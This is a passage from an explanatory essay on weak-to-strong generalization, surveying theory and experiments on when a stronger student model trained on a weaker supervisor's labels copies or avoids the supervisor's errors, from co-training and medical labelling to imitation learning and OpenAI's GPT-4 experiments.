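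A large misfit does not always mean a large gain, either. If the student cannot represent the whole truth, some of what it fails to copy may be correct. Suppose the supervisor's labels were u + 0.5v + z and the student had only u. The misfit would be 1.25, but risk would fall from 1 for the supervisor to 0.25 for the student, a gain of only 0.75. Charikar and colleagues produced an extreme case by swapping their models' roles, which gave the supervisor the better internal representation of the data. The misfit then measured how much accuracy the student lost.

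When the weak model supervised the strong one, the experiments agreed closely with the theory. One set used a pretrained two-layer network as the weak model and a pretrained eight-layer network as the strong one, and fine-tuned only the last layer on 100 new artificial tasks. The gain almost exactly equaled the misfit. The gain also tracked the misfit when small transformers supervised a larger one in predicting molecular properties such as solubility.

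They also used the supervisor's risk minus the misfit to choose among eight students, each trained by a different weak model to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat. The student with the lowest value, 0.90, was the most accurate, but its actual error was 1.07, and all eight students had higher errors than calculated. A more general version of their theorem allows for this with extra error terms for a student that can't quite represent the truth and has limited data.

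Most classifiers minimize log loss rather than squared loss, which makes the result harder to apply. Mulgund and Pabbaraju (2025), in *Relating Misfit to Gain in Weak-to-Strong Generalization Beyond the Squared Loss*, extend it using the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution is from another and depends on their order. Ordinary training puts the supervisor's labels first, but their theorem requires the student's output there. It also requires a convex class, which they approximate by averaging many output layers. With about 100 layers, the gain in their language and vision experiments matched the misfit well.

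Under ordinary log loss, a better fit to the teacher's marks can still come with a worse fit to the true marks, but the exact ratio between the two changes no longer holds. In the essay example, seeing the form lowers the student's loss on the teacher's marks by 0.44 bits and raises its loss on the true marks by 0.37 bits, from 0.36 to 0.72.

### A supervisor's accuracy does not settle what the student inherits

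Since the student learns only part of the supervisor's error, the total error does not reliably predict the student's risk. Li and Cai describe two cases in which the supervisors have the same average squared error of 5, with 4 units in one direction and 1 in another. The student can represent only one of the two directions and misses 2 units of the truth. Its risk is 2 + 1 = 3 if the larger error lies in the direction it cannot represent, but 2 + 4 = 6 if the larger error lies in the direction it can, which is worse than the supervisors' 5.

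In general, the supervisor's risk and the part of the truth that the student cannot represent determine only a range for the student's risk. The minimum is the unrepresented part alone, and the maximum is that part plus the supervisor's entire risk. Li and Cai prove that every value in between can occur, provided there is enough room both inside and outside the student's class. They also prove that unlabelled data is not, in general, enough to determine where in the range a student's risk will fall.

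A less accurate supervisor can therefore be the better choice. Suppose the truth is u + 0.5v and the student can use only u and v. If the labels are u + 0.5v + 2z, the supervisor's risk is 4, but the student ignores the z part and learns the truth exactly. If the labels are 1.5u + 0.5v, the supervisor's risk is only 0.25, but the student inherits all of it. Li and Cai show that when several supervisors are weighted by their own errors, the part of the student's risk that weighting can reduce may be arbitrarily many times larger than under the best weighting. In their simulation, the rank correlation between supervisors' accuracy and their value to the student was 0.70 when the errors pointed in random directions and 0.34 when they had more structure. All of their experiments use artificial data, and they leave open how often real supervisors show the same mismatch.

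### Students that shrink what they learn

The two-term formula holds for a student that projects. Many training methods also shrink what the student learns, by penalizing large weights or stopping early. Li and Cai prove that an extra term then appears for some combinations of truth and error. Their example is a student that halves every label. If the truth is 1 and the supervisor labels it 2, the student learns 1, because the supervisor's error happens to cancel the student's bias. With a correct label of 1, the student would learn 0.5.

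Shrinking the weights can also limit the damage from seeing a cause. If the student with u, v and z learns only half of each weight, it predicts 0.5u + 0.5z. It understates u but copies only half of the response to z, and its risk is 0.75 instead of 1.25. Real methods shrink some directions more than others. *What Makes a Strong Model?* finds that a student copies the teacher's error in the directions it has learned and suppresses it in the tail, the many directions in which its features vary least. The student might then copy little of the error from a cause that shows up only faintly in its features, even though it could in principle represent that cause.

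Whether a student beats its supervisor also depends on the amount of data. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study linear regression in which the student has the same features as its supervisor, with no penalty on the weights and no early stopping. They find that the student can beat the supervisor, but only if the number of supervisor labels lies within a certain range. With too few labels, the student doesn't learn enough of the task, and with too many it also learns the supervisor's noise. By the two-term formula, such a student would gain nothing from training on the supervisor's labels, because it can express all of the supervisor's errors.

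## Does it matter whether the student knows more about the world or more about the supervisor?

A student can know more than its supervisor in two senses. It may have evidence about the right answer that the supervisor never saw. It may also have the evidence the supervisor relied on, and be able to use it to predict the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. Capable models often have both advantages, but training on the supervisor's labels rewards only the ability to predict them.

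Let V be the evidence from which the supervisor labels, and W some further evidence that also bears on the truth. The true label Y depends on V and W, while the supervisor's label Ỹ depends on V and perhaps on chance. A student that sees both can work out Y. Its best prediction of the label, however, satisfies

P(Ỹ | V, W) = P(Ỹ | V)

so W drops out. The student in the three-feature regression ignored v for the same reason, and the diamond-vault thought experiment, in which a person with only camera footage judges the answers of a better-informed model, has the same structure.

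A student that sees W but not V has to guess at V:

P(Ỹ | W) = Σ P(Ỹ | V = v) P(V = v | W)

where the sum runs over all the values v that the supervisor's evidence could take. This student can predict an error only to the extent that W gives away whatever in V caused it.

### A rule that reads reports and a student that sees images

Suppose a hospital wants to train a model to find pneumonia in chest X-rays, using labels from a keyword rule applied to the radiologists' reports. The rule labels a patient "ill" whenever the report contains the word "pneumonia", even in the phrase "no sign of pneumonia". Half the patients are healthy, and 15 percent of their reports contain that phrase. Every ill patient's report contains the word. Out of 1,000 patients, the rule mislabels 75, all of them healthy, so its accuracy is 92.5 percent. (The numbers are invented.) The report is V and the image is W,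 and we assume that the image is enough to determine who is ill.

If radiologists use the phrase out of habit, regardless of what the image shows, then 15 percent of healthy images carry the wrong label, and nothing in the images indicates which ones. The best image-only student calls all the healthy images healthy. It agrees with 92.5 percent of the labels and is right about every patient. A student that also reads the report can reproduce the rule exactly, which lowers its log loss on the labels from 0.30 bits to zero. But it gets the same 75 patients wrong as the rule, even though it sees images showing that they are healthy.

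Medical knowledge makes no difference to fitting these labels. A three-line script that searches the report for one word would fit them perfectly, because it has the report and can compute the rule. An excellent radiologist who looked only at the images would disagree with 75 of the labels.

The image-only student is accurate only while the phrase is unrelated to the image. Suppose 50 of the 500 healthy patients have a visible scar from an old infection, and radiologists write "no sign of pneumonia" for 40 of them because the scar could be mistaken for disease. They also write it for 35 of the other 450 healthy patients. The rule still makes 75 errors, but it now labels 80 percent of the healthy patients with scars "ill". The image-only student therefore labels all 50 of them ill, including the ten that the rule labelled correctly.

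| What the student sees | Phrase unrelated to the image | Phrase linked to scars |
|---|---|---|
| An image too coarse to show scars | 92.5% agreement, 100% accuracy | 92.5% agreement, 100% accuracy |
| An image that shows scars | 92.5% agreement, 100% accuracy | 95.5% agreement, 95% accuracy |
| The report, with or without an image | 100% agreement, 92.5% accuracy | 100% agreement, 92.5% accuracy |

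A sharper image gives the student more knowledge about the world, but here it lowers accuracy by five points, because the scars it shows also help predict the wording of the report. We therefore can't use a fact's subject matter to classify it as "about the world" or "about the supervisor". The relevant test is whether the fact helps predict the supervisor's label once the true label is known. If nothing the student sees does that, the noise is class-conditional, meaning that the flip rates depend only on the true label.

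### Two views of a web page

In *Combining Labeled and Unlabeled Data with Co-Training*, Blum and Mitchell (1998) built a learning method on this condition. They identified course home pages among university web pages using two views of each page, the words on it and the words in links to it. They assumed that either view is enough to classify the page and that, among pages of the same class, the two views are independent. A predictor that uses one view can then supply noisy labels to a student that sees only the other.

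Let p be the share of course pages, c the share of pages that the predictor labels as course pages, and q the share of those labels that are correct. The predictor misses true course pages at the rate α and wrongly accepts other pages at the rate β:

α = 1 − qc/p

β = (1 − q)c/(1 − p)

Independence means that both rates stay the same whatever the student sees in its own view. Adding them gives

α + β = 1 − c(q − p)/(p(1 − p))

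which is below one whenever q is greater than p. The predictor only has to do better than picking pages at random.

Blum and Mitchell give the word "handouts" as an example of a weak predictor. Suppose 22 percent of pages are course pages, the word appears on 10 percent of all pages, and 40 percent of the pages with the word are course pages. The predictor then misses 82 percent of course pages and wrongly accepts 8 percent of the others. A student that copied its labels would answer "no" for every page, just as the student of the lenient code reviewer called every program safe.

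Blum and Mitchell's remedy is to flip some labels on purpose. Turning a random 43 percent of the negative labels into positive ones gives both classes the same flip rate, 47 percent. Because the rates are equal and below one half, the errors average out. By the formula for uniform noise, the student needs about 276 times as many labels as it would with clean labels, but the predictor can label any page automatically, which makes this requirement easier to meet. If nobody knows the two error rates, the student can try every possible number of flips and compare the resulting classifiers on separate data.

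The experiment used 1,051 pages from four computer science departments, and only 12 of these pages had labels at the start of each run. In every round, each classifier labelled the page it was most confident was a course page and the three it was most confident were not, and both classifiers then trained on the enlarged set. After 30 rounds, the classifier that used the words on the page had an error rate of 6.2 percent, compared with 12.9 percent when trained on the 12 labelled pages alone. The error rate of the two classifiers combined fell from 11.1 to 5.0 percent. The link classifier's error rate fell only from 12.4 to 11.6 percent, perhaps because links contain so few words.

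Blum and Mitchell doubted their own assumption that the two views are independent. It is somewhat plausible because different people write a page and the links to it, but they remark that the theorem can be read as showing why it is implausible, since independence would let a learner get nearly everything from unlabelled data. They also mention the opposite extreme, in which the two views are always identical. Like the student that reads the report, the second learner can then simply reproduce the first predictor's answers, so unlabelled pages may teach it nothing.

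### Medical scans labelled from their reports

Hospitals have tried the radiology arrangement with real scans. In *Cross-Modal Data Programming Enables Rapid Medical Machine Learning*, Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues (2020) asked clinicians to write short rules that label the text reports, averaging 14 rules per task and six lines of code per rule. One rule marks a report as abnormal if it contains a word that begins with "pneumo". Another relies on the tendency of short reports to describe normal cases. The rules often contradict each other or abstain, so a statistical model estimates each rule's accuracy from how the rules agree and disagree, then merges their votes into a probability. A neural network learns to predict that probability from the scan alone, because the report has not been written when a hospital needs the prediction.

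The four tasks were sorting chest X-rays and knee X-rays into normal and abnormal, finding bleeding in CT scans of the head, and detecting seizures in recordings of brain activity. The researchers measured ROC-AUC, the percent chance that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one. On average, the networks came within 1.75 points of networks trained on the same data with hand labels, which would take physicians years to produce. They beat networks trained on a tenth of the hand labels by 10.25 points. Writing the rules took less than eight hours of clinician time per task.

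For chest X-rays and head scans, networks trained with the rules showed no statistically detectable difference from networks trained on all the hand labels, and for knee X-rays they did several points better. For seizures, they only matched networks trained on a tenth of the hand labels. Adding more scans without changing the rules kept improving the networks, as one would expect if many of the rules' errors don't correspond to anything visible in the scans.

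This comparison is weaker evidence than it looks. According to the preprint of the same title (Dunnmon, Ratner and colleagues, 2019), a person made the "hand" labels for the 4,000 head scans by reading each report. For that task, then, the study compares two ways of reading the same text, though the test labels came from two radiology fellows who had to agree. ROC-AUC also can't detect the problem with scars. In the invented hospital, the label is "ill" for all ill patients, 80 percent of healthy patients with scars, and 8 percent of other healthy patients. A student that learned these probabilities would rank every ill patient above every healthy one and score a perfect 100, even though, at a cutoff of one half, it would classify every healthy patient with a scar as ill.

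For the two X-ray tasks, Dunnmon and colleagues also trained a student that does read the reports, a text network trained on the merged votes of the rules. They then used its labels in place of the votes to train image networks. The text network labelled reports on which every rule had abstained, and it ranked reports at least as well as the rules did, although the argument above predicts that it would only reproduce the rules. Image networks trained on its labels scored about 4 points higher than those trained on the merged votes. Where the rules abstain, there is no label to copy, and a network with limited capacity and data can pick up other words that go along with disease. The prediction that a student with V will reproduce the supervisor's errors is therefore safest for cases that the supervisor labels, and for students close to the best-fitting one.

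### When the supervisor knows more

In imitation learning, a student learns to act by copying an expert's decisions. The 2018 survey *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* points out that either the expert or the student may have better information. A person who guides a robot arm usually senses more than the robot does, but the robot may record the movement more precisely.

In the radiology example, the hidden phrase was a cause of error, so it helped the student to average over it. An expert's private evidence can also be the reason for its good decisions, and averaging then removes knowledge. Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, prove that a student free to adopt any policy based on its own observations ends up with

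π_student(o) = E[π_expert(S) | the student observes o]

Here π is the probabilities of the available actions, and S is the full situation the expert sees. The student learns the expert's average behaviour over all situations that look the same to the student, just as the image-only student learned the average label.

Averaging the supervisor's answers does no harm if the student only classifies and the supervisor is accurate. The average is then the true probability of each answer given what the student sees, and no predictor with the same inputs could improve on it. Averaging can do harm when the student chooses actions, because the best action for someone who lacks the evidence may be one that a well-informed expert never takes.

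Weihs and colleagues illustrate this with a row of doors. Opening the first requires a code and gives a reward of 1. One of the other doors, chosen afresh each time, gives 2, and the rest give −2. The expert sees which door gives 2 and opens it. A student that can't see this learns to open any door except the first at random, so with four doors its average reward is −0.67. It would do better to open the first door every time, but the expert never demonstrates that. Later training on rewards alone may not fix this, because the student would have to unlearn its habit and then find the code by chance.

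In another of their examples, the goal lies at one end of a corridor, and the student can see only one step ahead. The expert walks straight to the goal, which is as often on the left as on the right, so the student learns to step left or right with equal probability. If the corridor extends ten steps each way, the student takes 81 steps on average to see an end by this random walk, but only nine by walking steadily in either direction. In a two-dimensional version, students learned better policies from teachers whose field of view was closest to their own. Weihs and colleagues address the problem by training an extra network to predict the expert's action from what the student sees. The student imitates the expert where that network predicts well and learns mainly from rewards where it doesn't.

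Some hidden evidence does not matter, though. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) considers a student that learns to drive from drone footage, which shows the cars' positions and speeds but not the tail lights that drivers react to. In the paper's simplified model, the human driver always earns a reward of 1, but a student that perfectly reproduces the driver's behaviour given what the drone recorded earns only 0.5. If the tail light influenced the driver but not which action was best, the student could match the driver without seeing it. The paper's general theorem gives the condition under which a causal diagram alone guarantees that imitation can work: the student must observe enough to block every connection between action and outcome except the effect of the action itself.

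### Causes that the expert doesn't see either

A confounder is a hidden variable that influences several of the things a learner is trying to relate to each other. Shao, Kleine Buening and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding*, separate confounders that the expert sees from those that it doesn't. Their example is a student that learns to price airline tickets from past fares. The experts who set the profit margins know about seasons and events that are missing from the data. Operating costs also move the fares, but the experts don't know them when they set the margins. The recorded action is therefore

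a = π_expert(s, uᵒ) + uᵋ

where s is the recorded state, uᵒ is what only the expert sees, and uᵋ is what nobody sees. A student that clones the fares from their history h learns

E[a | h] = E[π_expert(s, uᵒ) | h] + E[uᵋ | h]

The first term is the best possible guess at the expert's decision. The second would be zero if costs were unrelated to the history, but costs that stay high for several weeks also show up in recent fares. The student could then learn to raise fares because fares have just risen, which no expert decided to do. As with the scars, the student can learn an effect if its inputs contain even a trace of the cause.

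Shao and colleagues' correction assumes that costs stop having an influence after a known number of steps. They look for a policy whose errors average to zero given only the history from before those steps, which can't contain information about current costs. The longer the influence lasts, the further back they have to go, and the less the old history helps to determine the policy.

Some of the misleading evidence can come from the student itself. Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues (2022), in *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts*, study an expert that knows which of five levers is right and a student that gets only noisy feedback after each pull. A student trained only on recordings of the expert treats its own earlier pulls as if the expert had made them. If the expert picks the right lever 95 percent of the time, a single random pull makes this student 95 percent sure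 of a lever that has a 20 percent chance of being right. In some settings the feedback is never enough to correct that false confidence, and the student repeats its first choice for 2,000 pulls, so it is right in one episode out of five. Students that learn from their own behaviour discount their earlier pulls and match the expert wherever the feedback carries any information.

A student may also see the expert's private evidence only after training. Suppose a doctor chooses between two drugs based on a blood test, and the records leave out the test but show that half the patients got each drug. A student that later sees test results can't tell which result calls for which drug, because a doctor who did the opposite could have produced the same records. Tennenholtz, Hallak and colleagues (2021), in *On Covariate Shift of Latent Confounders in Imitation and Reinforcement Learning*, use the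 term "ambiguity set" for the policies that fit the data equally well. They prove that if the mix of cases may also have changed, and the missing fact has no effect on how situations unfold, one policy in this set can be optimal while another is the worst possible. A student that also receives rewards can still benefit from such records.

### Language models that learn from better-informed copies of themselves

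On-policy self-distillation deliberately gives the supervisor private evidence. The teacher and student are copies of the same language model, but only the teacher is given a reference solution along with the problem. Training pulls the student's next-word probabilities towards the teacher's on text the student wrote. *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested a model with 1.7 billion parameters on its own failed attempts. From the same starting text, the teacher reached a correct answer in 77 percent of cases and the student in 37 percent. The teacher's rate fell to 32 percent with an unrelated reference, so its advantage came from the solution. The paper proves that the best student matches the teacher's average over the possible references, which is the same result that Weihs and colleagues obtained.

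*PAST* (2026) proves that the averaging can leave the student with nothing to learn. The task is to write a string of zeros and ones in which every digit is the same. The student picks each digit at random, so with ten digits it succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's attempt and writes that digit in every position, so it always succeeds. But at each step, given what the student has written so far, the hidden digit is equally likely to be zero or one. Averaged over both cases, the teacher's advice gives zero and one equal probability, which is how the student already picks, so the student learns nothing.

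*DOPD* (2026) compared runs in which only the teacher, only the student, or both received the extra information. When only one had it, performance improved slightly early in training but declined later. When both had it, the student came to rely on it and improved less than with ordinary distillation. Researchers disagree about why these failures occur. *DAPD* (2026) attributes them to the difference in information rather than the quality of the teacher alone, since performance held up once both sides of the comparison had matching information. *One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, attributes the harm to the kind of information, and notes that the same hints can hurt models trained to reason at length while helping models trained to follow instructions.

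### Who sees the cause, and what the student learns

| Who sees the fact | Example | What the best-fitting student learns |
|---|---|---|
| Supervisor only | The phrase in the report, or the door with the prize | The supervisor's average response, which can remove errors but also knowledge |
| Student only, and the fact doesn't affect the labels | An image, for a student that also has the report | To ignore the fact, even if it settles the truth |
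| Student only, and the fact affects the labels | A swapped marking form that the teacher doesn't notice | The supervisor's errors |
| Both | The phrase, for a student that reads the report | The supervisor's response to the fact, right or wrong |
| Neither | Operating costs behind airline fares | Nothing about the fact if it is unrelated to the student's inputs, and otherwise whatever part of its effect they reveal |

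## Do strong models copy the errors of weaker models that supervise them?

When one language model labels text for another, the student usually receives everything that makes the labels vary. The supervisor's answer depends on the text, which the student also receives, and on the supervisor's weights, which stay fixed. If the supervisor always gives the same text the same label, H(Ỹ | X) is zero, and the best-fitting student reproduces every label, right or wrong. Real students have finite data and limited training, so they fit the labels less closely, and the size of that gap determines whether they can be more accurate than their supervisors.

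Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, ran the founding experiments on this question at OpenAI. They fine-tuned a small pretrained model on true labels, which made it the supervisor, and had it label fresh examples. They then fine-tuned a larger pretrained model on the supervisor's labels. For comparison, they also fine-tuned the larger model on true labels, and they treated the result as a ceiling on what the student could achieve. Their main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

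PGR = (student's accuracy − supervisor's accuracy) ÷ (ceiling − supervisor's accuracy)

A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its supervisor, and a PGR of 1 means it did as well as if it had trained on true labels. A higher PGR doesn't always mean a more accurate student. In one of the smaller experiments, the supervisor was AlexNet, an early image classifier with an accuracy of 56.6 percent. One student reached 64.2 percent, compared with 74.9 percent when trained on true labels, so its PGR was 42 percent. A weaker student reached only 60.7 percent, but its PGR was 58 percent because it reached only 63.7 percent with true labels.

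The main experiments tested models from the GPT-4 family on three kinds of task. The largest model took about ten million times as much computation to pretrain as the smallest. On 22 language tasks, converted to yes-or-no questions, PGR was above 20 percent even with very weak supervisors, and often above 50 percent for the largest students. On chess puzzles, it was near zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40 percent when the supervisor and student were close in size. The third task was to predict which of two chatbot answers people preferred, as the reward models used to train ChatGPT do. PGR on this task was usually about 10 percent and almost never above 20 percent.

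Students beat their supervisors in nearly every setting, but the supervisors' labels didn't always help. In chess, some students with much weaker supervisors did worse than the same model without any fine-tuning.

### How much did the students copy?

Burns and colleagues measured how often the student and the supervisor gave the same answer. On yes-or-no questions,

agreement = supervisor's accuracy − P(only the student is wrong) + P(both are wrong)

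A student that got everything right would agree with its supervisor as often as the supervisor was right. With plain fine-tuning, agreement was often noticeably higher than the supervisor's accuracy, so most of these students' mistakes were on questions that the supervisor had also got wrong. Burns and colleagues take this as a sign that the students imitated some errors. Part of the overlap could also come from questions that are hard for any model.

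Larger students agreed less with the supervisor's errors than smaller ones did. On a yes-or-no question that the supervisor gets wrong, disagreeing with it is the same as being right, so this partly restates the finding that larger students are more accurate. But larger students also have more capacity to fit whatever labels they receive, which could have led them to copy more of the errors. Larger students also had a higher loss on the supervisor's wrong labels, so the trend doesn't depend on counting only yes-or-no answers.

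The paper's main text describes this trend as occurring without early stopping (ending training before it is complete), but according to the appendix, the weak-to-strong runs on language tasks did stop early, based on agreement with held-out supervisor labels. The chess and chatbot runs did not stop early, and agreement still fell as student size increased, so early stopping cannot be the whole explanation.

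Burns and colleagues suggest that large pretrained models may have difficulty fitting the errors of smaller ones, at least when fine-tuned on relatively little data. Other researchers had already found it surprisingly hard to train one network to match another's predictions exactly. The larger model receives the text that caused the smaller model's mistake, but it may have no easy way to predict that mistake from the text.

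### Students learn the errors late

A student can learn a supervisor's errors without memorizing any individual label. In the chatbot experiments, each student went through the training data only once. When the student was much larger than its supervisor, its accuracy on true labels often rose at first and then fell well before the end of that pass. Since no example was repeated, the student must have been learning a pattern in the errors that carried over to new examples.

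To measure how much this hurt performance, Burns and colleagues stopped training when accuracy on true labels was highest. They call this cheating, because a real developer in this position would have no true labels. Stopping then raised PGR by about 5 percentage points on the chatbot task. On the language tasks, it raised PGR by 15 points compared with training to the end, and by 10 points compared with stopping when agreement with the supervisor was highest.

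They also changed the training target to make the student less dependent on its supervisor. Their confidence loss is equivalent to ordinary log loss with a mixed label:

target = (1 − α) × supervisor's probability of "yes" + α × student's own answer

The student's own answer counts as 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no". The cutoff between them is adjusted for each batch so that half of the examples count as "yes", because the tasks have equal numbers of both answers. The weight α rises from zero to 0.75 for the largest students, and to 0.5 for the others, during the first 20 percent of training.

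Suppose the supervisor gives "yes" a probability of 10 percent, while the student leans towards "yes". At α = 0.75, the target is 0.25 × 0.1 + 0.75 × 1, or 0.775, so training makes the student more confident in an answer that the supervisor rates as unlikely. When α is above one half, the target always favors the student's answer, however confident the supervisor is. The supervisor's label for an example can then lower the student's confidence in its answer but cannot reverse that answer. The student learns what the task is from its supervisor early in training and mostly keeps its own answers later, when it would otherwise start to learn the supervisor's errors.

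With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR on language tasks from about 25 percent to nearly 80. It did slightly worse than plain training for smaller students, and it didn't help or did harm on a few datasets. Agreement with the supervisor fell mainly because students copied fewer mistakes. In a few of the most successful cases, students agreed with the true labels more often than with their training labels. On yes-or-no questions, this happens only if the student repeats fewer than half of its supervisor's mistakes.

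Even after plain training on a supervisor's labels, the student has more correct information than its answers show. Burns and colleagues trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations, on true labels. Averaged over some of the language tasks, the probe was 72 percent accurate on the original model and 78 percent accurate on the model fine-tuned on the supervisor's labels. The second figure was noticeably higher than the accuracy of the fine-tuned model's own answers. Fine-tuning the whole model on true labels gave 82 percent accuracy.

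### The same error rate with different errors

If students copy few errors because the errors are hard for them to predict, they should copy more when the errors are easier to predict, even at the same error rate. An appendix to the paper describes three tests of this prediction.

The simplest test used linear classifiers on SciQ, a set of science questions. A mid-sized model converted each question into a list of numerical features. The supervisor could use only the first k features and learned from 10,000 true labels. The student could use all the features and learned from the supervisor's labels on another 13,000 questions. The student could therefore reproduce the supervisor exactly by giving the remaining features no weight. Under Li and Cai's risk formula, it would inherit all of the supervisor's error. In the test, the student improved very little on the supervisor and agreed with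 it much more often than the supervisor was right.

Burns and colleagues then replaced these labels with true labels, randomly flipping enough of them to match the supervisor's accuracy. The same student became substantially more accurate than its labels. In a third version, they randomly flipped some of the labels from a supervisor with 300 features. The student averaged out the random errors but kept the predictable ones, so it was about as accurate as the supervisor had been before the flips.

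The next test used full fine-tuning on language tasks. For each task, Burns and colleagues prepared six sets of labels with the same error rate:

| Which labels are wrong | What could help a student predict the errors |
|---|---|
| Those that a weak model got wrong | Whatever confuses a small model |
| A random selection | Nothing |
| Those for the longest prompts | Length |
| Those for the shortest prompts | Length |
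| Those where the strong model with true labels is least sure | The strong model's own doubt |
| Those where that model is most confidently correct | The strong model's own confidence |

Suppose 30 percent of the labels are wrong and the student can work out every true answer. If the errors are random, the best-fitting student is right every time, so its PGR is 1. If the errors are on the longest 30 percent of prompts, the best-fitting student gets all of those prompts wrong and is no more accurate than the labels, so its PGR is 0.

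Although the actual students were not best-fitting, their results also varied widely between the six sets. Students trained on a weak model's errors often improved at first and learned the errors later, though the confidence loss reduced this. Students learned errors on the longest prompts much faster, and those trained on random errors often kept improving throughout.

In the last test, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by ending every prompt with the supervisor's answer and a question asking what the student thought. The student could then read the supervisor's mistakes in the prompt instead of having to predict them.

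| Training method | Average PGR on the original tasks | Average PGR with the supervisor's answer in the prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Plain fine-tuning | About 0.2 | 0.002 ± 0.003 |
| Confidence loss | About 0.8 | 0.046 ± 0.108 |

The gain from plain fine-tuning disappeared almost completely. The confidence loss still gave a worthwhile gain on several tasks, but its average gain is too uncertain to distinguish from zero. This is likely because students learned almost immediately to repeat the supervisor's answers, so their own answers already matched the supervisor's by the time the loss gave them most of the weight.

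This is the paper's clearest evidence that students will copy errors they can easily predict, though the setup is extreme. It also limits what one can conclude from the larger students that copied less, because those students had never learned to imitate small models. Future models may find human errors easy to predict, as Burns and colleagues warn.

### Why limited training copies less

Several recent theories describe what happens when a student's data or training are limited.

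Yao, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, prove a limit on how much a student can gain. They measure error and disagreement by Kullback-Leibler divergence and assume that models never give any answer a probability of zero. Then

student's error ≥ supervisor's error − C × √disagreement

where C is a constant whose value they don't give. Charikar and colleagues had shown that, under their assumptions, the student gains at least as much as it disagrees with its supervisor. This bound limits the gain from above. Training on the supervisor's labels reduces disagreement, and so reduces the most that the student can gain. The bound does not explain why a student would leave out the supervisor's errors rather than the truth.

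One reason is that a student learns some patterns faster than others. Oliveira and Paquette (2026), in *Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory*, analyse a student that starts from zero and follows the slope of the squared loss. At time t, it has learned this share of each pattern in the supervisor's labels:

1 − e^(−ψt)

where ψ is larger for patterns that are more prominent in the student's features. Take one pattern with ψ = 1 and another with ψ = 0.01. At t = 5, the student has learned 99 percent of the first and 5 percent of the second. At t = 500, it has learned all of the first and 99 percent of the second. If the truth lies in the fast pattern and the supervisor's error in the slow one, stopping at t = 5 gives the student nearly all of the truth and very little of the error. If training continues forever, the student's error rises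 to that of the supervisor.

Oliveira and Paquette also find a limit to how much early stopping can achieve. If the truth is scaled to have a squared size of 1, the student's error is at least the square of the supervisor's error, so a supervisor error of 0.01 means a student error of at least 0.0001. For some simple targets, a well-chosen stopping time achieves an improvement of this order. When the truth combines simple and complex patterns, the patterns may need different stopping times, and the gain can be smaller.

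These results assume unlimited unlabelled data, an infinitely wide student, a supervisor whose only weakness is having too few neurons, and networks in which only the last layer is trained. They also describe an approximation to the networks' errors. It closely matches simulations, but the paper does not prove that it always holds.

The theory reproduces the rise and fall in accuracy that Burns and colleagues observed, and it suggests when early stopping will fail. An error that depends on something as obvious as prompt length may be one of the first patterns a student learns. Stopping early would then preserve the error and end training before the student had learned some of the correct patterns.

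A penalty on large weights can have a similar effect to stopping early. *On the Mechanisms of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Moniri and Hassani, 2025) studies a supervisor and student that use the same features in linear regression, each with its own penalty. The supervisor's error comes partly from noise in its training labels. Suppose the true weights have a total squared size of 1 and the supervisor uses no penalty. Its weights are the true ones plus noise of squared size 0.25, so its error is 0.25. A student with plenty of data and a penalty that shrinks each weight by a fifth reduces the error from noise to 0.16 but adds 0.04 by shrinking the true weights, for a total of 0.20.

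If the supervisor had used the right penalty, its error would already be 0.20, and the student would only increase that error by shrinking the weights further. Moniri and Hassani prove more generally that, with this kind of penalty, the student can beat its supervisor only if the supervisor's penalty was too small. If the student has fewer examples than features, its own penalty may also have to lie within a certain range, and sometimes no penalty works. Their proofs assume normally distributed inputs and let the numbers of examples and features grow together.

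The student can beat a well-tuned supervisor if the student's penalty suits the task better, for instance by shrinking irrelevant features more than relevant ones. Moniri and Hassani suggest that better pretraining might have this effect. They also analyse small neural networks that take a single training step on a task with an easy, specialized part and a hard part that is common to many tasks. The supervisor learns only the easy part. A pretrained student can learn that part from the supervisor while keeping its own knowledge of the hard part. By contrast, the best-fitting student in the earlier three-feature example gave no weight to a relevant feature that its supervisor had ignored. Brief fine-tuning may preserve knowledge that training to the optimum would remove.

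A shortage of labels can have the same effect, even without a penalty or early stopping. Zeinalpour and Najafi also study students with more features than their supervisors. How much of the supervisor's error passes to the student depends on whichever is scarcer, labels or student features. If labels are scarcer, the student beats its supervisor only when the number of labels is within a limited range. If features are scarcer, the student has to be wide enough to benefit, and extra labels help. Zeinalpour and Najafi also cite a large 2025 study of language models by Busbridge and colleagues, in which the gain eventually disappeared as the number of supervisor labels grew, even when the student was much more capable.

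The theories agree that some limit on learning can filter out errors, but they don't show that any particular limit will work in practice. A limit helps only if it keeps the student from learning the errors more than it keeps it from learning what is correct. Burns and colleagues tried strengthening weight penalties, randomly switching off parts of the network during training, restricting how far the weights could change, and adding random noise to the labels. None of these improved the results, although they didn't fully tune each method.

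### When the student's data differ from the supervisor's

The experiments so far draw the supervisor's and the student's examples from the same source. But in practice, a hospital might train a supervisor on its own patients and use it to label scans from another hospital. In *Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?*, Liu, Dong and Lei (2025) study what happens when the two sets of examples contain different shares of a minority group, such as cows photographed in a desert instead of a pasture.

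Their theory covers regression in which both models have the features they need, but the supervisor represents group differences in a more complicated way. The supervisor's error comes from noise in a limited training set. In the simplest case, the two models represent the groups in unrelated ways, and the group-related parts of their errors are proportional to

supervisor: (minority share in test data − minority share in supervisor's data)²

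student: (minority share in student's data − minority share in supervisor's data)²

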